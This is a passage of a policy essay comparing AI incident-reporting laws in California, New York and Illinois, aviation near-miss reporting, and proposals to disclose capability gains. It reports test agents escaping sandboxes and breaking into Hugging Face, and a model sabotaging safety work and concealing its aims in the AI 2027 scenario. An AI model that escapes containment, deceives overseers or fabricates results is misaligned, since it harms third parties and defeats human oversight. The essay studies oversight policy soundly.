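Having to comply with several laws is a more serious burden. A company must work out separately whether an event counts under each one, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and scope. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said it would ideally have federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026 (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The case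 for uniform rules is strong, but uniform rules could require either broad or narrow reporting.

The trade groups also argued that a developer cannot report incidents in systems it does not control. If another company downloads a model, modifies it and runs it on its own computers, the original developer may never learn of an incident. This would be a serious objection if SB 53 required developers to know about every incident, but its deadlines start only when the developer discovers one. Widening the list of reportable events would not change that.

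### Trade secrets and security details

Industry's warnings about secrecy were mostly about other parts of the bill. In July 2025 the trade groups compared publishing details of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. Legislators later reduced the detail that companies had to publish. In September the groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to Cal OES, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe".

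The same worry applies to incident reports, although SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. Bommasani and colleagues think that companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. They also strongly believe that AI companies could become more open without giving up security or competitive advantage, because the industry's norms are so immature.

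A public-records exemption stops journalists and competitors from requesting a report, but it doesn't stop hackers. SB 53 also requires Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but the agency may still be unable to keep out a capable foreign intelligence service, and the more it stores, the more it could lose. This risk is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the first report and to spend money on security, but a weak reason to limit reports to serious harm, because the gravest incidents are often the ones whose details would most help an attacker.

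### Fifteen days to get the facts right

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with New York's 72-hour rule and asked whether an effective response required a prompt report. It responded by adding the emergency notice and keeping 15 days for the ordinary report. This is a sensible defence of the longer deadline, because people trying to contain an emergency should not have to write a careful account of it at the same time, and an early guess about the cause could mislead officials.

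The trade groups thought even 15 days might be too few, because a company might not know all the facts by then. They are probably right about complicated incidents, but that weakens the case for 15 days over three. If neither deadline allows a full investigation, the state will have to rely on a preliminary report and later amendments under either one.

More time improves a report only if the company uses it to investigate. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A company could wait until day 15 to file a statement it could have written on day 2. Requiring companies to preserve their records and update the state would do more for accuracy than the extra 12 days.

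### Who has changed position

Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have publicly called for a stronger SB 53 since the Hugging Face hack. Newsom's office has moved more gradually. In September 2026 a spokesperson defended the governor's record, saying SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and in November state officials recommended expanding incident reporting. The spokesperson's description fits the yearly review of which companies the law covers better than the list of incidents, which has no such review.

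Washington has moved towards faster reporting. The draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a 15-day deadline, which their later FRONTIER Act shortened to 72 hours, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. None went through, and the department said its systems were never compromised. Even so, the White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*.

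Some of the experts behind the California report have also shifted their emphasis. The 2025 report warned about receiving too much information, while *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the state will need to ensure that companies report "sufficient information on serious incidents". This wording still limits the duty to serious incidents, but an incident can be serious without anyone being hurt.

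## The view that near misses should be reported, and within days

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two airliners passing within a few hundred feet of each other. Supporters of a wider duty want AI developers to report their own near misses within days. They argue that near misses are much more common than disasters, so a government that hears about them learns sooner. Suppose that one in every hundred times a model escapes from a developer's test systems, somebody is injured. After 50 escapes, there is still about a 60% chance that nobody has been injured (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A near-miss rule would give the state 50 accounts of how models get out, while under the present laws it might not have heard of any of them.

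Some supporters of SB 53 made a similar argument for the bill itself. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues for incident reporting because governments need to intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". Under SB 53's harm conditions, however, reports of most kinds of incident can prompt governments to intervene only after the first injury.

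Supporters of this view want different things. The sponsors of the RAISE Act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted both a broad definition and a short deadline. Scott Wiener wrote a broad definition into SB 1047 and then accepted a narrow one in SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, has mostly stressed that models can be dangerous before release. OpenAI, which joined them in August 2026, asked for monitoring and security rules but did not mention the deadline in its request.

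### The definitions the two states gave up

Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" (the term in the drafts on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker) to the Attorney General. An event would have qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to report after learning of an incident or reasonably believing that one had occurred. New York now has the same deadline and reasonable-belief test.

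New York's legislators used nearly the same list in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. In the text that appears as Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, a "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or one of four other events, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
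- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm here meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. That casualty threshold was higher than the "more than 50" in the present laws, but an incident was reportable even if it only made such harm more likely. The table compares how the two approaches treat events that injure nobody and cause no great damage.

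| Event | June 2025 version of the RAISE Act | Present law in both states |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights | Reportable if it showed increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| A model breaks out of a test and attacks another company's server | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if the model also deceived its developer and met the test for deception |
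| The controls that stop a model helping with weapons fail for a week | Reportable on the same condition | Not reportable |
| A model disables its developer's monitoring and hides the fact | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The older definition would have left developers a good deal of discretion. Taken alone, its entry on autonomous behaviour is extremely wide, because AI agents routinely take steps that no user asked for, such as installing a missing program. Whether an incident had to be reported would therefore have depended almost entirely on the risk test. A company could have argued that a model which broke into a server to look for test answers had not made a disaster with 100 casualties any more likely. The better answer is that the break-in shows the model could also break into a server for a more harmful purpose.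 But the company would have been the first to decide, as it is now.

SB 1047 might have given the state more expertise to question such decisions. An earlier version of the bill included a specialised Frontier Model Division under a board, and the California State Assembly's committee analysis called the result "a strong framework for effective oversight". Legislators removed the division before passing the bill.

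### How New York kept its 72 hours

The RAISE Act already had the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test when its sponsors first introduced it in the Assembly as A. 6453. Governor Hochul's counter-proposal in late 2025 would have replaced them with California's deadline of 15 days from discovery. Hochul initially treated the proposal as her best offer, according to Route Fifty. The legislators could not accept weakening the bill that much, and for a time the talks seemed stuck.

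The sponsors eventually recovered both the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on reasonable belief. They also won a requirement that developers' safety plans describe their measures in detail and explain how the company will "handle" risks, where Hochul's text had said "approach". Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists both reporting provisions among the improvements over California's law. It also accuses technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill.

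The sponsors did not recover their June 2025 definition of an incident, so New York applies a fast deadline to California's short list of events. For learning about near misses, the definition probably mattered more than the deadline. A state with the sponsors' definition and a 15-day deadline would learn of many events that New York will not learn of at all.

New York's reasonable-belief test will still lead companies to report some near misses. Early in an investigation, a company may have good evidence that a qualifying incident has happened and later find that it did not. If the investigation is still under way at the deadline, the company must report anyway.

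### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

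Illinois chose New York's deadline of 72 hours. Developers must report critical safety incidents within that time to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber had approved, the only trigger is "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. It omits New York's alternative trigger, the developer's own determination. The bill also requires 24-hour notice for imminent danger to life and has New York's maximum penalties of $1 million and then $3 million.

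The Illinois act again uses California's list of incidents. Three of the four entries in the engrossed bill require harm that has already happened, so the bill covers fewer near misses than the Daily Herald's description, "any incidents that could cause harm", suggests. The act closely follows the definitions in the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Two of the three states have therefore adopted a short deadline, but none has adopted a definition wide enough to cover near misses generally.

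Illinois did add a yearly independent audit of large developers, which could make reporting more reliable. Under the engrossed bill, the audits begin in 2028 and cover the section on safety frameworks, not the separate section that requires incident reports. Auditors would still have reason to look at incidents, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them, and the company must follow its own framework. But if an auditor found that a company hadn't reported a near miss, the company usually wouldn't have broken the law.

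### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Its global affairs team published the request on LinkedIn, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) quotes the two proposals. One was to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. The other was to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, "to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

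Neither proposal would shorten the 15-day deadline or add to the list of critical safety incidents. If California adopted both and changed nothing else, a developer would have to monitor for a model breaking into another company during a test, but might not have to report it. The proposals still matter for near misses because OpenAI's wording covers conduct that "could" compromise a third party, even if no one is injured, and legislators could easily attach a reporting duty to it. Monitoring would also help with any deadline that runs from discovery, because a company that does not look for incidents will not discover them.

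Automated monitoring will not catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a survey by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Most of those incidents did not involve models escaping from tests, and a hidden escape might be harder for people to spot than a service failure. The figure still suggests that a developer needs ways for staff and outsiders to raise an alarm, as well as monitoring software.

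OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had also backed the New York and Illinois laws, which set 72-hour deadlines. The company called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Hugging Face's chief executive had gone further on 3 August, calling for laws that force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

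Calvin has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill closely, and Encode was one of the three organisations behind SB 53, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. Calvin mocked some of the company's phrasing but welcomed the specific request. Calvin wrote that it helps to have OpenAI say a model can be dangerous before its release, because policymakers still find the idea novel. A spokesperson for Wiener did not respond to Politico's questions about the request. California's legislative session was in its last days, leaving little time for an amendment.

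OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its own stronger safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told the reporter that the same expense could keep smaller competitors out. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection has some force against compulsory monitoring but less against a duty to report near misses, because a short report costs little to write and a company that can pay for 10^26 operations of training is not a typical start-up.

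### What California's officials recommended in November

In September, Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

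The Governor of California's list of the report's recommendations includes one on incidents, which is to "expand safety incident reporting". The list does not specify new kinds of incident or a new deadline. The same item would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The shutdown power strengthens the case for near-miss reports. Under SB 53, Cal OES can currently do little with a report except review it, pass it on and count it in a yearly summary, so an early report has limited practical value. An official who could order a shutdown would need to know about a dangerous model quickly, before it hurt someone. The governor's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" of this kind, in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Ziosi and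 co-authors expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as AI improves.

### The lesson from aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

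The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of errors and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the regulator with reports of their own errors. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the FAA and the industry to urgent hazards, and publish the reports in a searchable public database. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

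Those numbers are a partial answer to the worry that a broad duty to report would overwhelm an agency. Analysts with aviation experience screen every report, and only some get a full analysis. Cal OES would need similar experts in AI, but it would be dealing with only a handful of companies.

Many writers on AI incidents have made the comparison. Bommasani's California report based its proposed reporting system on those in healthcare and transport, according to Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance*. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk fields formally monitor near misses to detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, drew a looser parallel with the safeguards governments built for cars and air travel.

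The comparison is weakest on the question of who reports. If a pilot reports an error to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for an unintentional violation, provided there was no crime or accident and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. A company that reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act gets no such protection, and its account of its own failure could help an attorney general build a case under another law. Penalties for not reporting give companies a reason to report, but the state can impose them only if someone discovers the unreported incident.

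Who receives a report can also affect how much it reveals. NASA cannot punish a pilot who reports to it. Cal OES is in a fairly similar position because only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, though Cal OES may pass reports on. Illinois sends every report straight to its Attorney General, who enforces the act. An AI company's lawyers will therefore read a draft report much more carefully than a pilot's union reads a pilot's, and a careful draft may leave out details others could learn from.

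Whistleblower protections are the closest thing in these laws to the pilot's channel, because they let individual employees speak. A pilot can tell NASA about a wrong turn without having to prove a "specific and substantial danger". California and Illinois require either such a danger or a breach of the act, so an engineer who sees a model get out of a test and do no damage may not be sure of qualifying.

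Aviation's rules for companies make a better model. US airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of a short, specific list of serious incidents, including a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. A separate FAA programme lets airlines avoid fines for many violations if they disclose them promptly and fix them. AI rules could do both, requiring companies to report a few plainly described near misses, such as any theft of model weights or any case of a model breaking into another company's systems, and offering leniency to companies that voluntarily report others.

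Even then, AI near misses would be harder to learn from than aviation ones. An airliner type may fly for 30 years, so a flaw reported this year will still matter in ten. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and a report about one model's behavior may be out of date before an official has acted on it. Reports about a company's practices, such as how it isolates models during tests, should stay useful for longer. Near misses would also be hard to count, because a thousand copies of a model can make the same mistake in an afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

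### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

A company that must report within 72 hours will sometimes get the facts wrong. It may blame a customer for something its model did by itself, or report a theft of model weights when an employee had only made a careless backup. Officials who act on the first version could warn the wrong people, and a company that has put a mistaken explanation in writing may be slow to drop it. Requiring reports of near misses would make this worse, because they often leave less evidence than actual incidents.

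The usual reply is that a developer can amend its first report when it learns more, which SB 53, the RAISE Act and the engrossed Illinois bill all allow. SB 53's good-faith exception for misleading statements should also reassure a developer that reports an honest first estimate and labels it as one.

But because amendments are optional, a developer that files a mistaken report on day 3 and discovers the error on day 20 may leave it uncorrected. The EU's AI Act handles this a little better, because it lets a provider submit an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. The Act also sets deadlines by the kind of harm, allowing 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a serious incident is based on actual harm and leaves out near misses.

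A near-miss rule could borrow the two-stage report. Within 72 hours, the developer would give the date, the model, what it had observed and what it had done to contain the problem, but would not have to explain the cause. A fuller account would follow after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Most facts in the first report would come from the company's logs, which are much less likely to be wrong than an early theory about why the model acted as it did.

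## The view that capability gains should be reported before any incident

Even a near-miss rule requires a report only after something goes wrong. Short-timeline forecasters want developers to disclose a major new ability when they first find it, whether or not the model has misbehaved. A law could require this with a capability trigger, a rule that makes a report due once a model can do something specified. For example, a developer might have to report that its new model can run AI research projects from start to finish without human help, even if every project has gone perfectly.

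### The proposal of October 2024

On 15 October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball made a joint proposal in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and later took a job at the White House (Transformer, *We need to know what’s happening with AI*). They disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 but agreed that nobody knew how fast AI would improve, and that the leading companies published so little of their research that the public, and even many experts, had no idea what those companies were building.

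Under their proposal, a company should inform the public when it first observes that a model still in development has reached "a novel and major capability". The company's own safety plan would determine what counts as major. The company would disclose only that the model had the capability, not how the model gained it. The notice could go through the federal government's AI Safety Institute, which could leave out the company's name.

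The article also proposed that companies publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, along with their "safety cases", or arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive parts, and officials would not have to approve the arguments. It suggested the whistleblower protections in the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point. Neither California nor New York has since required companies to announce a capability when they first observe it.

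Most transparency proposals would require disclosure later, when a company releases something. Anthropic's suggested rules, for example, would have a company publish a description of a model when it deploys the model or adds a substantial new capability to it. If "deploys" means releasing the model to customers, a company could follow that rule and still use a new model in-house for months before publishing anything.

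Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public to know about capability gains for two reasons. They thought badly informed voters and legislators might pass harmful laws or fail to act when they should. They also thought that if only AI companies and a few senior officials knew about a world-changing system, the resulting imbalance of power would be incompatible with republican government.

### Who learns what in AI 2027

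*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) presents a detailed scenario of how such secrecy might come about. OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind, focuses on models that are good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next.

AI 2027 measures the effect with an AI R&D multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, but it covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

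The table gives the multipliers in *AI 2027* and compares OpenBrain's best model with the best one it has released.

| Date in the story | AI R&D multiplier | Best internal model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | 10 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | 25 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini |
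| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini |

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release it. The only people who know its full abilities are the team that works on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the National Security Council and the Department of Defense, and China steals the weights.

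By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3, but America's allies know almost nothing. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but then defined deployment as external release only. The public gets access in July to Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that the model may be working against the company.

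The AI 2027 scenario can't prove that events will go this way. It is more useful for checking whether a set of rules would work under the conditions its forecasters fear. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about four in five of the futures they considered would be slower.

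### What the forecasters have said since

The forecasters' policy ideas have become more ambitious. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh recommended a joint congressional committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The committee would investigate AI companies' activities for about two years and could subpoena confidential information. Most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with the post, which describes the US government as of 2025. Unlike Cal OES, such a committee could ask about a company's unreleased models at any time.

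On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for the US and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The plan, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, favours making nearly all frontier AI research public as it happens, while keeping model weights secret. This would disclose far more than a notice that a model has gained some ability. Semafor reported the next day that the plan had drawn criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

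The project's timelines have mostly shortened during 2026. They centre on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, another author of AI 2027, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

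A further update from the AI Futures Project, published after the July plan, moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. Its simplest model uses only three assumptions, all Kokotajlo's median guesses. They are that AI now doubles the speed of the companies' software engineers, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028. This date depends heavily on the doubling time, and would be early 2030 if the gain doubled every ten months instead. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

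In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. In November, many forecasters reconsidered their timelines after a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

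Some employees of frontier AI companies share some of this concern. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

### The argument against waiting for incidents

The forecasters' case against relying on incident reports has four steps:

1. The danger comes from what models can do.
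2. Models become more capable inside companies before the public sees them.
3. They can become much more capable without any accident.
4. A duty that waits for an accident therefore tells the government too late.

A model's abilities limit how much harm it could do, but whether it does any also depends on its behaviour and safeguards. The safety team's finding about Agent-2 shows that the model might survive outside the company, but doesn't establish whether it would try to leave. Agent-3-mini gives an amateur alarmingly good instructions for a biological weapon once an outside evaluator has retrained it, but terrorists can get little from the version on OpenBrain's servers because its safeguards are very hard to get around. Officials who knew only what a model could do would have an idea of the worst case, but not of how likely it was.

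AI systems' skill at AI research hurts nobody directly, but it speeds up the development of every other ability, including dangerous ones. The forecasters watch it closely for this reason.

Developers almost certainly use new models before releasing them, for varying lengths of time. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors take until July to release anything close to what it had in January. The gap was shorter in a real case: the AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April.

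How much a six-week secret matters depends on the speed of research. At a multiplier of 10, six weeks would bring 60 weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms. Competition may keep the gap small. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 when other companies match its previous model, and Agent-3-mini when they begin to catch up again. A company with a long lead has less reason to release anything, so outsiders would probably know least when one company was furthest ahead.

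A model that does excellent research is working as its developer intended, so there is no incident to report. But more capable agents running in larger numbers have more chances to do something alarming, and the escapes of 2026 taught officials something about what current models can do. A large capability gain without an accident may be less likely than the forecasters' argument suggests.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of a model's capability because it depends on how well the company isolates its models, how closely it monitors them, and luck. A careful company with the most capable model might have nothing to report for a year, while a careless company with a weaker model might file reports every month.

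Visible accidents could even become rarer as the danger grows, if a real model behaved like Agent-4. Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain, but it doesn't try to break out of its datacentre, because it can gain more by keeping the company's trust and helping to design its successor. This part of the argument is speculative, since it requires a model that has hidden aims and conceals them well. The simpler point about research going well doesn't need that assumption.

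AI 2027 illustrates how incident reports could come too late. Most of the scenario takes place in 2027, when both SB 53 and the RAISE Act will be in force. The January finding that Agent-2 could survive outside OpenBrain would not count as an incident because it is a test result. The theft of Agent-2's weights in February would count only if it led to a death or injury. In the spring, Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data and hides its failures, but OpenBrain could easily conclude that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The July discovery about biological weapons would not count either, because it hurts nobody.

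The first event that probably qualifies comes in September, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 has been sabotaging work on keeping AI under control. Tools for reading its internal activity also show it dwelling on deception and takeover. New York's reasonable-belief test might require a report within 72 hours. But the company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial, and they could also argue that some of it came from tests that the laws exclude.

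By then the multiplier is 50. If each multiplier in the table stays the same until the next date, OpenBrain makes 63 months (more than five years) of ordinary algorithmic progress in the eight months from the start of January to the end of August (2×3 + 3×4 + 2×10 + 1×25). The state would receive its first incident report after all of that progress.

The states might still learn that Agent-2 could escape because, as Ball notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, both laws also cover risks from internal use. OpenBrain would not have to mention in its summaries of those risks that the model had tripled the speed of research, unless it connected the speedup to one of the listed catastrophes.

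AI 2027 also raises a problem for the forecasters' own argument. The White House learns about Agent-2 early in 2027 without any reporting law, because OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch. It then lets the company continue, largely for fear of losing to China. Early information changes little in the story while only a few people have it. Once the public finds out in October, Congress issues subpoenas and the government sets up an oversight committee within days or weeks. The argument is convincing that incident reporting would tell officials too little and too late, but less convincing that telling an agency sooner would be enough.

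### Would disclosure speed up a race?

A company that hears that a competitor's model can now do most of its own research has reason to hurry, both because it learns that this is possible and because it learns that it has fallen behind. Kokotajlo and Ball tried to limit this effect by keeping the method secret and letting the AI Safety Institute withhold the reporting company's name. Withholding the name would not protect much, since only a handful of companies could be responsible and their engineers talk to each other.

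The forecasters' better reply is that the race has already begun. Kokotajlo told the Senate that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. One more notice would probably add little pressure on either company. In AI 2027, secrecy also fails to keep information from China, which knows about Agent-2 months before Britain does. Marsh similarly notes that in the real world, bad security works rather like transparency, and better security could make a secret leap in AI more likely.

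This reply is weaker when applied to governments. The AI Futures Project has found no sign that China's leaders have merged the country's AI projects and fully backed them, as they do in mid-2026 in the scenario. A public announcement that an American company had automated its research might persuade them to do so. Marsh would accept some of that risk, because an agreement to limit AI requires each government to know how advanced the other's AI is. He suggests that mutual transparency about AI progress would be a good first deal. But an announcement made before talks begin could make an agreement harder to reach.

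### Telling the government but not the public

The advocacy group ARI has proposed that developers confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research, once a quarter and whenever there is a material change. The filings would help officials keep safety standards up to date with advances that the public can't see. Developers would report without waiting for an accident, and their competitors would learn nothing unless a filing leaked.

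IFP prefers publication. Its first recommendation in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is that frontier companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in AI R&D automation. Outside experts could then build their own forecasts, do better safety research, and point out mistakes that a small government office had missed.

Confidential filing deals well with the worry about competitors, but it would create the small circle of insiders that Kokotajlo and Ball warned against. As a compromise, companies could inform the government at once and publish a short notice some months later. A three-month delay would do the public little harm if research moved at ordinary speed, but at the speeds in the later part of AI 2027, the company would already have replaced the model by the time the notice appeared.

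### False alarms and wrong forecasts

A company might announce that its model could do a researcher's job, then discover a month later that the model could do so only on neat, well-defined problems. Such mistakes seem likely, because even specialists find research ability hard to measure. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of its scenario. After several false alarms, officials could come to ignore the next report.

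Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal reduces this problem by using thresholds from the company's safety plan, which the company should be testing for anyway. But a company could write its plan so that few abilities counted as major. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows it. A mistaken report wastes a few days if it leads only to questions from an expert, but it could cost the company a great deal if it can lead to an order to stop using the model. In that case, staff would have a strong reason to interpret doubtful results as below the threshold.

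The forecasts may be wrong. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved by well over a year in a single update, so nobody should plan around a particular date. Other researchers expect slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a podcast published on 27 November 2026, in which Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, put it at around 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

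Erdil and Kokotajlo nevertheless agreed that a serious plan was needed at either probability. This is the forecasters' best answer, and it supports disclosure better than a pause or a ban. Pausing AI for ten years would cost a vast amount if the danger were decades away. A duty to report a few major abilities would cost a company little in a year when its models gained none of them. The state would still have to pay for experts who could understand the reports, and hire them before the first one arrived.

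## Did the AI incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Other developers disclosed similar incidents over the following months. The officials were right that the OpenAI incident was not one of the three kinds of critical safety incident that require harm. But it is less clear than the officials or most press accounts suggested whether the models had deceived OpenAI in the legal sense.

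### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can hack into software. To measure the agents' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without access to the open internet, but they escaped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company did not intend to release, though agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

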